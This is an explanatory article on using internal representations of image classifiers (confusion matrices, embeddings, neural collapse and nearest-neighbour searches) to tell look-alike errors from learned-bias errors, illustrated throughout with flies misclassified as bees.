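# Using internal representations to explain individual misclassifications in image classifiers

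## The question and the parts of a classifier it concerns

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and picks one class from a fixed list. Its builders train it on pictures that people have labelled, then count how often it picks the right class for new ones. When it gets a picture wrong, there are usually two possible explanations. The object may look like a member of the class the model picked, or the model may have learned to connect that class with something irrelevant, such as a background. It matters which explanation is right because the first calls for sharper pictures and finer distinctions, while the second calls for different training data. Telling which one applies to a single picture requires evidence about what the network computed to reach its answer.

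A classifier labels two photographs "bee". One shows an ordinary fly on a yellow flower. The other shows a hoverfly on a plain wall. Hoverflies are flies, but many have banded bodies that imitate bees and wasps, which deters predators. For both photographs, the true class (the class the image belongs to) is "fly" and the predicted class (the class the model gave it) is "bee".

Both errors are plausible. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) found that a standard classifier labelled computer-generated flies "bee" far more often when the fly sat on a flower. The classifier had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, where photographs of bees tend to include flowers, often much larger than the bee. In the experiments of *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*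 (2022), edits that raised three ImageNet classifiers' confidence in "bee" added features of flowers rather than of the insect. People misidentify hoverflies too. Volunteers in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* identified hoverflies less accurately than the bees and wasps that hoverflies imitate. However, *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues, 2026) gives hoverflies and wasps as an example of visually similar insects, and reports that its model can correctly classify insects that look similar but are taxonomically distinct.

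### What a confusion matrix counts and what it loses

The usual first look at a classifier's errors is a confusion matrix, a table with one row per true class and one column per predicted class. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ holds $C_{ij}$, the number of test pictures of class $i$ that the model labelled $j$. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, errors everywhere else. Since some classes have more test pictures than others, analysts often divide each cell by its row total, as in *Which Anatomy Matters Under Limited Labels?* (2026):

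$$\widetilde{C}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}$$

This gives the share of class $i$ images that the classifier labeled $j$. The fly on the flower and the hoverfly on the wall each add one to the same cell, so the table doesn't distinguish them.

One cell of a confusion matrix can combine errors with different causes. In *Successes and limitations of pretrained YOLO detectors applied to unseen time-lapse images*, Ștefan, Stark and colleagues (2025) ran a detector (a program that finds and classifies objects in a picture) on pictures from smartphones fixed above flowers. The detector labelled 11 of 145 individual flies as bees or wasps, a normalised value of 0.076. Six of the 11 were hoverflies, and they were about as large and sharp in the picture as the hoverflies it classified correctly. The other five were flies that experts could not assign to a family from the picture, and they were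 smaller and blurrier than their correctly classified counterparts. Eleven insects is a very small sample, and a comparison based on six hoverflies could easily miss a real difference. Still, the cell seems to mix errors due to mimicry with errors due to poor image quality. All 11 insects were on flowers, so the pictures cannot rule out that the flowers also contributed.

Researchers who study errors closely tend to assume from the start that similar errors can have different causes. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) note in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* that a model can misclassify samples of one class for different reasons. Wiles and colleagues first grouped their errors by predicted label, then split each group by how the network represented the images, to avoid merging different causes.

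When there are many classes, each cell of the confusion matrix also holds few errors. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) reports that 1,000-class models make about 8 errors per class on clean pictures, and these could fall in any of 999 wrong classes. The study had enough errors to analyse only after adding noise, blur or low contrast, and each class's errors then went mostly to a few wrong classes.

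The matrix does keep the pair of true and predicted classes, and the same pairs can recur in new data. In *The Value of Being Wrong*, Zhao and Yu (2026) used photographs of 200 bird species to test a model that takes images and text together. They recorded its errors on a labelled collection as pairs of true and predicted species, then looked at its errors on separate photographs. Of these new errors, 94.2% repeated a recorded pair, and the hundred most common pairs covered 45.5%. How often each species appears as a wrong answer does not explain this. In the first collection, the hundred most common pairs covered 42.1% of the errors, and when Zhao and Yu randomly shuffled the wrong answers among the birds, that figure fell to 10.6%.

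The 94.2% should be read with caution, though. The model named only about 15% of the birds correctly without worked examples, so it had already made 4,766 errors before the new photographs came in, and Zhao and Yu give no shuffled figure for the 94.2% itself. The hundred most common pairs averaged about twenty photographs each, in a collection with about thirty per species. So for many species, the model seems to have given most of the photographs the same wrong name. This looks more like a failure to learn the right name than a series of close calls, and a more accurate classifier might repeat the same mistakes less often.

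Other work also suggests that different models have trouble with some of the same classes. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) lists the five hardest classes for each of two networks with different architectures, and "otter" and "girl" are on both lists. "Man" and "boy" each appear on one, and the paper counts "man", "boy" and "girl" among its ambiguous labels. A confusion matrix is therefore a good guide to which classes to examine. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) recommends checking a pair's labelled data for interchangeable samples if different models keep confusing that pair. But a high count in the fly–bee cell applies equally to both photographs above, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

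### From picture to embedding to class scores

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, enters a network as about 150,000 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small filters over the picture and respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these responses into patterns that span more of the picture. A vision transformer first cuts the picture into squares. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each into a list of numbers, and mixes information among the lists layer by layer.

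An image's embedding at a given layer is the list of numbers the network computes for the image at that layer. When no layer is specified, "embedding" means the list at the penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores. In ResNet-50, the convolutional network that Wiles and colleagues tested, that list has 2,048 entries.

Abid and colleagues divide the network at such a point into a "bottom", which turns the picture into an embedding, and a "top", which turns the embedding into class scores. When the cut falls at the penultimate layer, the top is a single linear layer, the head. It holds one list of weights $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for every class $c$, both fixed by training, and computes the score of that class from the embedding $h$:

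$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction. So whenever a model labels a fly "bee", this margin must have been positive:

$$s_{\text{bee}} - s_{\text{fly}} = (w_{\text{bee}} - w_{\text{fly}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{bee}} - b_{\text{fly}})$$

The head's only input is the embedding $h$, so two pictures with the same embedding get the same scores, even if they show different things. The margin is a single sum that combines contributions from the insect's body and the petals, so we can't tell from a confident "bee" prediction alone which of the two produced it.

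Embeddings also make it possible to measure how alike two pictures are to the network. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to long lists of numbers. Cosine similarity, which *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses to pick the most similar pair out of three images, compares only directions:

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2} \qquad\qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

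Here $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$, its distance from zero. The nearest neighbours of an image are the stored images, usually from the training set, whose embeddings are closest to its own by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. The two measures can rank neighbours differently. The embedding (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than to (3, 3) by Euclidean distance (1 against 2.83), but closer to (3, 3) by cosine similarity, because they point in the same direction. Many researchers, including Zhao and Yu, first scale every embedding to length one, which makes both measures give the same ranking.

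### Look-alike errors and learned-bias errors

A core feature is a property of the object itself that helps define its class, such as a zebra's stripes. A spurious cue is a property that went with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as snow behind a dog. A look-alike error happens because the object shares core features with the predicted class, while a learned-bias error comes from a spurious cue or from a kind of image being scarce in one class's training data. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides learned bias the same way, into "misleading" associations (grass appears mostly with dogs, so a cat on grass is classified as a dog) and "missing" ones (the training data has hardly any white dogs, so a white dog is classified as a cat).

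The easiest way to apply the definitions is to ask what would have to change for the prediction to be correct. For the fly on the flower, replacing only the flower should be enough. For the hoverfly on the wall, the background isn't the cause, so either the animal would have to look less like a bee or the model would have to make finer distinctions. For the white dog, changing the background doesn't help, and the natural remedy is to add more images of white dogs to the training set.

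A correlation in the data does not by itself prove a fault in the model. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a correlated feature spurious when the classifier picks it up as a feature of the class. In one of its examples, an ImageNet classifier labelled a group of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird"; in the training data, such feeders appeared only with hummingbirds. By the same reasoning, a flower behind a misclassified fly is a reason to suspect that the classifier relied on the flower, but it does not prove it.

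A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose an embedding has only three entries, for banding on the body, the amount of flower in the picture, and fly anatomy (large eyes, short antennae). Suppose these count +2, +1.5 and −2 towards the margin of "bee" over "fly". The model answers "bee" if the margin is positive.

| Picture | Banding | Flower | Fly anatomy | Margin | Margin with the flower gone | Margin with banding cut to 0.1 |
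|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fly, large flower | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | +1.2 | −1.8 | +1.2 |
| Banded hoverfly, bare wall | 1.6 | 0 | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Banded hoverfly, large flower | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | +4.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Faintly banded hoverfly, small flower | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

The first two pictures get the same margin for opposite reasons, and one change to each shows which reason applies. The banded hoverfly on a large flower is harder to diagnose because either cause alone would have produced the error. The error remains when only one cause is removed, so an experimenter who tested them one at a time might wrongly dismiss both. With the faintly banded hoverfly, the error needs both causes, so removing either one corrects it, and the experimenter might blame whichever they removed first. Errors in real embeddings are even harder to diagnose, because the entries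 have no names and a single edit to a picture usually changes many of them at once.

Even "look-alike" is not a fixed category, because a network's measure of likeness is a product of its training. Before the smartphone study, Stark, Ștefan and colleagues (2023), in *YOLO object detection models can locate and classify broad groups*, tested the same detector on pictures like those it had trained on, and it accurately distinguished hoverflies from bees and wasps. The average insect filled about 34% of the frame in the training collection but only 7.5% in the smartphone pictures. The hoverflies' resemblance to bees was enough to cause errors in the smartphone pictures but not in the earlier test.

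Human judgements of similarity are not a fixed standard either. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that these judgements shift with context and are not even symmetric, so no single distance can capture them. However, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports that networks do capture the similarities people perceive among closely related things, and fail mainly on the wider structure of human concepts. Flies and bees are fairly close relatives, so "looks like a bee" probably means something similar for a person and a network, though this may not hold for more distant pairs.

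An error caused by relying on texture can be both a look-alike error and a learned bias. Suppose a network gives much weight to surface pattern and little to outline, and labels a furry fly "bee". This is a look-alike error because the fly really is furry, as bees are. It is also a learned bias, because the weighting came from training and a person who attended to the outline would not have made the mistake. For years many researchers held that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape, though much less so with modern training methods or designs. They also found that the preference varies by field, with models relying more on colour in medical imaging and more on texture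 in satellite and aerial imagery. If the preference depends that much on the training data, it is partly learned, and an explanation that mentions only the resemblance between the two objects is incomplete.

### Other causes to rule out first

Some errors belong under neither heading. The simplest is a label error, where the recorded label is wrong or incomplete and the model's answer may be right. Label errors are common enough to check for every time. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) found that 12.3% of ImageNet's wildlife images were mislabelled. Only 2 of the 50 pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" were correct. About half of those labelled "leaf beetle" were wrong, and many of these showed ladybugs, which have their own ImageNet class, so a model that correctly answers "ladybug" is marked wrong. Wrong labels in the training set teach the model to make the same mistake. For example, ImageNet's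 training pictures for "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, include actual tigers.

A picture may also contain several objects but have a label for only one. Mahfoud and colleagues left out 740 videos that showed two or more insects, partly to avoid mislabeling the cropped pictures. In *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026), "person" shares much of its information with "handbag" and "backpack", which people carry but which look nothing like people.

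Poor image quality covers blur, small size and odd colour. Abid and colleagues give the example of a pathologist whose slides have different hues from the training images. Correcting the colours fixes the predictions without retraining the model. Blur also makes similar classes harder to tell apart, because it removes the fine details that distinguish a fly from a bee.

Finally, the object may be of a kind that was absent from the training data. An ordinary classifier trained only on flies and bees must label a moth as one or the other, and every neighbour it can retrieve from its training set will also be a fly or a bee. Mahfoud and colleagues' classifier can instead fall back on a broader group, such as "insect", when its confidence in a narrower one drops below 0.6.

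## What distance between embeddings can and cannot show

When a classifier labels a photo of a fly on a flower "bee", an obvious next step is to look up the training images whose embeddings lie closest to the photo's. If the nearest ten are all of bees, this doesn't show that the insect's appearance caused the error, because ordinary training arranges the embeddings so that the nearest ten would usually be bees even if the flower caused it.

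### Neural collapse

Researchers often keep training a classifier long after it has stopped making errors on its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how embeddings change during this stage. They trained 480 convolutional networks, using three designs and seven standard image collections, including ImageNet. As training went on, the embeddings moved towards the same simple arrangement across collections and designs, a process they named neural collapse.

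Let $h_{i,c}$ be the embedding of training image $i$ of class $c$, and let $C$ be the number of classes. The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of class $c$, and the global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training images. Neural collapse has four properties, where the arrow means "approaches as training continues".

Variability collapse (NC1) means that the images of each class bunch ever more tightly around their class mean:

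$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top \to 0$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ measures how training images scatter around their own class means. Researchers usually compare its size with that of $\Sigma_B$, which measures how the class means scatter around the global mean.

Equal spacing (NC2) means that all class means end up equally far from the global mean, with the same angle between every pair of different classes $c$ and $c'$:

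$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert - \lVert\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rVert \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The class means form an equilateral triangle with three classes and a regular tetrahedron with four. The general shape is a simplex equiangular tight frame, which spreads equally long, equally angled vectors as far apart as possible.

Alignment (NC3) concerns the head. Let $W$ hold the head's weights, one row per class, and let $M$ hold the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$, one column per class. Up to an overall scale, the two become the same:

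$$\frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F} - \frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F} \to 0$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The nearest-class-mean rule (NC4) describes the resulting predictions. The class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest to the embedding:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \;\to\; \arg\min_c \lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

Expanding the squared distance shows where this rule comes from:

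$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2 - 2\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and equal spacing makes the last term the same too. So the closest class mean is the one with the largest product in the middle term. Because of alignment, that product ranks the classes exactly as the head's scores do. Papyan and colleagues prove that if variability has vanished and the class means are equally spaced, an optimal linear head must have the other two properties.

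The errors of interest occur on test images, and the share of these on which the head and the nearest-class-mean rule disagreed tended towards zero as training continued. *Neural Collapse*, a review of this work by Kothapalli (2022), describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. Once a network had memorised its training data, its outputs came to resemble those of a classifier that takes a vote among the nearest training images.

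### Why the neighbours repeat the prediction

Suppose every training embedding lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its class mean. A misclassified fly lies at distance $r$ from the "bee" mean and at distance $r'$ from the next closest class mean. Every training bee is then at most $r+\varepsilon$ away from the fly, and every training image of another class is at least $r'-\varepsilon$ away. So whenever

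$$r' - r > 2\varepsilon$$

all the bees in the training set come before the first image of anything else. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the only exceptions are images almost equally far from two class means. The argument doesn't require the misclassified image itself to lie close to any class mean.

A list of ten bees therefore adds little to the prediction "bee". The fly on the flower, the hoverfly on the wall and a real bee mislabelled as a fly would all get such a list.

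Under complete collapse, the distances between class means also become uninformative, because they are all equal. The "bee" mean is as far from the "fly" mean as from the "aircraft carrier" mean, and Papyan and colleagues conclude that no pair of classes is more prone to confusion than any other. Real classifiers do confuse some pairs far more than others. Either their class means are not quite equally spaced, or new images of some classes land closer to the wrong mean, which can't be seen from the distances between means.

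Some errors will have neighbours with mixed labels. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared copies of a network saved at different points in training. On a collection of small photographs and one of handwritten digits, the class probabilities changed more between copies for misclassified test images than for correctly classified ones. They attribute this to many errors lying near a boundary between classes, where $r'-r$ is small. Mixed neighbours would then suggest a borderline case, but they would not show whether a fly was borderline because of its flower or its stripes.

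Distances to the class means may be more useful for spotting objects of a kind absent from the training data. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) sorted each test image's distances to all the class means, using a distance that adjusts for how much embeddings vary in each direction. Images of known classes had one small distance and many large, similar ones, while the smallest distance stood out less for images from other collections. A misclassified insect that is far from every class mean might therefore be neither a fly nor a bee. However, Kim and Yoon compared familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, so their results don't show how often this inference would be right for misclassified images.

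### What survives inside a class

Neural collapse is a limit that many networks stay well short of. Kim and Yoon note that perfect collapse is rare with finite data and standard training. For some networks it is impossible, because $C$ equally spaced class means need at least $C-1$ dimensions. ImageNet's 1,000 classes need 999 dimensions, but the embeddings of ViT-B, a common vision transformer, have only 768. ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048.

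Measurements from 2026 also show that collapse depends on the network and how it was trained. *The Sign Code* (2026) trained plain feed-forward networks of many widths and depths on photographs of house numbers. It counted collapse as meaningful only if the scatter within classes fell below a tenth of the scatter between classes, and in most of the networks the scatter within classes was still the larger of the two. The networks were not convolutional, and they trained for 80 passes through the data, against 350 for most of the networks in the 2020 study. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse also depends on the algorithm that adjusts the weights.

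*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) gives one reason good training results don't guarantee collapse. A common training recipe penalises large weights in the head but not large embeddings. Training can then shrink the head and enlarge the embeddings by the same factor, which reduces the penalty and leaves every score unchanged. This allows the training objective to approach zero without the classes collapsing.

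A learned bias may prevent collapse. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) trained a network on small photographs with a planted bias, meaning a spurious cue deliberately added to the training data. Early in training, accuracy rose quickly on images whose cue matched their class, and the measures of the first three properties fell quickly, as they do when classes collapse. But the classes did not fully collapse, which the paper attributes to the associations the network had already formed with the cue. If naturally occurring biases have the same effect, neighbours may be more informative in biased networks than the theory of collapse suggests.

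Even when the standard measures show collapse, the small variation that remains can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, to make Coarse CIFAR-10, then trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, on the five merged labels alone. This training did not reward the network for separating airplanes from dogs, and the embeddings formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts.

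Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the original classes. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, used a clustering program to split each merged class into two groups without any labels, and trained a new linear classifier on those groups. It reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as the same network trained with all ten labels. The structure was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

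This matters for diagnosis because the class "bee" might contain similar groups, such as bees on flowers and bees on plain backgrounds. If so, the neighbours' labels would still repeat the prediction, but finding that the neighbours were bees on flowers could suggest that the flower contributed to the error.

The same study gives reasons not to rely on this. The structure appeared in two network designs but not in a third, VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. It was also weaker when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on 20 natural groups of classes, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, while buses and trains stayed apart from the bicycles. Bees on flowers and bees on leaves differ much less than airplanes and dogs, so their embeddings may separate less clearly. Finally, Yang and colleagues studied whole classes, not the neighbours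 of individual errors.

Other measures of a network's activity can keep variation that embeddings lose. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) built a connectome for each class and layer, an idea borrowed from brain imaging, where a connectome maps which regions are active together. Late in training, these connectomes grew more variable within each class while the embeddings bunched together.

Earlier layers are also less closely tied to the final answer. In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) applied the nearest-class-mean rule at several depths in convolutional networks. The earlier the layer, the more often the rule's predictions differed from the network's, on both training and test images. Neighbours from an earlier layer are therefore less certain to match the network's prediction. But later layers still process that layer's output,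 so a resemblance at the earlier layer may have played no part in the error.

### The score gap as a sum

The head doesn't compare an image with individual training images. Written out entry by entry, the margin of the predicted class $p$ over the true class $t$, or score gap, is

$$s_p - s_t = \sum_j (w_{p,j}-w_{t,j})\,h_j + (b_p-b_t)$$

An entry of the embedding contributes a lot to the error if it is large and its weights for the predicted and correct classes are very different. If the two weights are equal, the entry contributes nothing, however large it is. Euclidean distance doesn't take these weights into account, so a difference of 1 counts the same in every entry.

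Two images can have embeddings that are far apart and still receive identical scores for every class. ResNet-50 computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from an embedding with 2,048 entries, so the embedding can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. Movement in these directions counts as much towards distance as movement in any other direction.

### Two errors with the same gap

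A smaller version of the bee-and-fly model, again with invented numbers, shows how the gap and the distances can diverge. The embedding has two entries, for how bee-like the body is and how much flower the picture contains, and the gap between "bee" and "fly" is

$$\text{gap} = 2\times\text{body} + 1\times\text{flower} - 1.5$$

The fly on a flower has the embedding (0.4, 1.0), so its gap is 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.5 = +0.3. The hoverfly on a wall has the embedding (0.9, 0), so its gap is 1.8 + 0 − 1.5 = +0.3. The classifier labels both "bee" with the same gap. The hoverfly image has no flower to remove, but removing the flower from the ordinary fly's image lowers its gap to −0.7 and changes the label to "fly".

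Suppose the training set contains three pictures: a bee on a flower at (1, 1), a bee on a plain ground at (1, 0) and a fly on a wall at (0.2, 0). The fly on a flower is closest to the bee on a flower, at a distance of 0.6. The hoverfly is closest to the bee on a plain ground, at a distance of 0.1. Both errors have a bee as their nearest neighbour, so the neighbour's label can't distinguish them. The neighbours' backgrounds differ, and in this example they point to the right explanation.

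That clue depends on which pictures are in the training set. If the picture of the bee on a plain background were missing, the hoverfly's nearest neighbour would be the fly on the wall, at a distance of 0.7, because the bee on a flower is 1.0 away. The head would still output "bee" if its weights stayed the same.

It also depends on the scale of the axes. Divide the flower entry by 4 in every picture and multiply its weight by 4:

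$$\text{gap} = 2\times\text{body} + 4\times\frac{\text{flower}}{4} - 1.5$$

Every picture keeps exactly the same gap, so every prediction stays the same. The distances do not:

| Misclassified picture | Flower axis | To bee on a flower | To bee on a plain ground | To fly on a wall | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly on a flower | original | 0.60 | 1.17 | 1.02 | bee |
| Fly on a flower | divided by 4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 | fly |
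| Hoverfly on a wall | original | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | bee |
| Hoverfly on a wall | divided by 4 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 | bee |

Rescaling has changed the nearest neighbour of the fly on a flower from a bee to a fly. Someone who saw only the original version might say that the picture resembles a bee on a flower, while someone who saw only the rescaled version might say that the network had represented the insect as a fly. Yet the two classifiers give the same answer to every picture, for the same reason. Dividing by only 1.8 is enough to change the neighbour.

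Cosine similarity happens to be steadier in this example. In both versions, the fly on a flower is most similar to the bee on a flower (0.92 and 0.95). But cosine similarity gives the hoverfly the same score with the fly on the wall as with the bee on a plain ground, because all three embeddings point in the same direction.

### Changing the neighbours without changing the predictions

The example is a special case of a general result, which Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states for any layer followed by a linear one. Let $D$ be any invertible matrix, that is, any linear change of the embedding that another matrix can undo. Apply it to every embedding and undo it in the head:

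$$h' = Dh, \qquad W' = WD^{-1}, \qquad W'h' = WD^{-1}Dh = Wh$$

All scores stay the same. The squared distance between two embeddings $x$ and $y$, however, becomes

$$\lVert Dx-Dy\rVert^2 = (x-y)^\top D^\top D\,(x-y)$$

Rotating or reflecting the embeddings preserves every distance, and stretching them equally in all directions preserves the order of the neighbours. Stretching some directions more than others can change that order, as it did in the example.

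Cain tried this on a small convolutional network that classified 68% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. The network gave the same prediction for every image after the change, but each image's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after had an average overlap of 0.72. This is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so it corresponds to roughly eight shared neighbours out of ten. Cain describes an almost identical figure from another experiment as about 28% of neighbours changing, but the share replaced is nearer 16%.

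A change of two neighbours in ten is moderate, and the experimenter chose the matrix. It matters more whether ordinary training leaves the scale of each direction to chance. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived an exact answer for linear models of the kind that recommend films or products. Under one common training objective, the scale of each direction is arbitrary. In an extreme case, one permitted choice of scales makes all items completely dissimilar to each other without changing the recommendations. Under another objective, which penalises the size of each set of embeddings separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, so the similarities are not arbitrary. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those similarities are the best measure of likeness in meaning.

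They expect deep networks to have similar problems, but their proofs don't cover such networks. In a reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problems to the training objective rather than the measure, and shows that constraining every embedding to length one during training removes the freedom to rescale. Scaling the embeddings to length one only after training, as many researchers do, does not remove it, because training may already have stretched the directions unequally.

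Neural collapse also limits the stretching. In the example, the average of the two training bees is (1, 0.5). On the original scale, both errors are closer to this average than to the training fly on the wall, so the nearest-class-mean rule gives the same predictions as the head. Once the flower axis shrinks, the fly on a flower is closer to the training fly (0.32 against 0.61), and the rule disagrees with the head. Stretching a fully collapsed network like this would undo the collapse. Distances therefore become less arbitrary as the network gets closer to full collapse, but the neighbours' labels then add less information to the prediction.

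*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that if two models of the same family give identical output probabilities, and the data and classes are varied enough, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear change. As *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) explains, being varied enough requires the class weights to span the whole embedding space, which is possible only with more classes than embedding entries. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has fewer than half as many classes as entries, so two of them with identical output probabilities could have embeddings that differ in other ways too.

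Stretching one axis can change distances, but it leaves each term of the score gap unchanged because the entry and its weight change by reciprocal factors. A rotation leaves all distances unchanged but changes the terms because it mixes the entries. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) concludes that interpretations of statistical models that use embeddings should not rest on the values of single coordinates.

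One quantity is the same under every invertible change. If an edit to the picture moves its embedding from $h_{\text{before}}$ to $h_{\text{after}}$, the gap changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{gap} = (w_p-w_t)\cdot(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})$$

In the example, removing the flower lowers the gap by 1 on both scales (1 × 1 on the original and 4 × 0.25 on the rescaled one). Cain therefore recommends either using quantities that don't depend on the choice of coordinates or fixing the coordinates by a stated rule before measuring similarity. Conversely, retraining only the head can change predictions without changing any image's neighbours.

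### What each explanation predicts

Neighbours alone can't settle which explanation is right, so it helps to write down in advance what each explanation predicts for other tests. Training-data attribution estimates how a prediction would change if certain training images were removed or reweighted. A concept change moves the embedding along a concept direction, in which a named property such as "flower" increases. An image change edits the picture and runs it through the network again.

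The examples in the table are the hoverfly, the fly on a flower and the white dog mistaken for a cat. The entries hold only if each error has a single cause and each edit changes only what it is meant to change. The entries for neighbours are the least reliable, because they also depend on the embedding preserving the relevant differences within the predicted class and on its scale not hiding them.

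| Test | Look-alike error: hoverfly on a wall | Spurious cue: fly on a flower | Scarce kind of image: white dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Bees with similar bodies, on various backgrounds | Bees on flowers, including some whose bodies look quite different | Cats, many of them white |
| Attribution | Removing bees with similar bodies narrows the gap most | Removing bees on flowers narrows the gap most | Giving more weight to the few white dogs narrows the gap most |
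| Concept change | Less "banding" corrects the answer; a change in "flower" does not | Less "flower" corrects the answer | Less "white" corrects the answer; a change in background does not |
| Image change | Hiding the bands corrects the answer; a new background does not | Replacing the flower corrects the answer | Recolouring the dog corrects the answer; a new background does not |

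## Looking up the nearest training images for one error

Looking up the nearest training images is usually the easiest way to start investigating a single error, because it requires no retraining and no edited pictures. It does require several choices, each of which can change which images the search retrieves.

### The procedure

1. Choose a layer. Most people use the penultimate layer because the head computes the scores from it alone, but its neighbours tend to repeat the predicted label. Neighbours from earlier layers have more varied labels and share simpler properties such as colour.

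2. Choose a distance and a way of scaling the embeddings. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, standardised each entry to the same average and spread, scaled each list to length one, and then used Euclidean distance. Standardising cancels the kind of stretching that turned the fly's nearest neighbour from a bee into a fly in the earlier example, though not changes that mix entries together.

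3. Choose the pool of images to search. The training set is the natural choice, since the network learned its associations there. A pool of held-out images can instead reveal other errors of the same sort.

4. Choose how many neighbours to retrieve. Wiles and colleagues looked at ten and Caicedo and colleagues at eight, few enough for a person to inspect. Ten images give only a rough idea of how common something is. If five out of ten randomly chosen images show a flower, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

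5. Search the whole pool, then search the predicted class and the true class separately. If every neighbour in the whole pool has the predicted label, the first two lists are identical, and only the true-class list adds anything.

6. Count which labels, objects and settings recur in each list, and make the same count for a random sample of each class.

For the fly on the flower, searching the whole pool might return ten bees on flowers. If the ten nearest flies are all on walls and leaves, the training set may contain few flies on flowers, which would make a learned bias more plausible. If the nearest flies are on flowers too, a complete lack of such pictures can't explain the error, although flowers could still be much rarer in pictures of flies than in pictures of bees.

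### Searching at every layer

Nobody has to settle on one layer. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, searched at every layer and turned the neighbours' labels into a measure of how well the training data supports a prediction. At each layer $\lambda$, their method finds the $k$ training images most similar to the new image $x$ by cosine similarity and collects their labels in a list $\Omega_\lambda$. For each candidate class $j$, it then counts the neighbours with any other label, across all layers:

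$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda} \bigl|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\bigr|$$

This count is the nonconformity of the label $j$, and a high value means that few neighbours support it. How high is too high depends on the network and the data, so the method borrows a technique called conformal prediction, which judges a new case against held-out cases with known labels. It computes the nonconformity of each held-out image with its own correct label, and calls the set of results $A$. The support for class $j$ is the share of held-out images that fit their correct labels no better than $x$ fits $j$:

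$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

The prediction is the class with the largest $p_j$, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is one minus the second-largest $p_j$.

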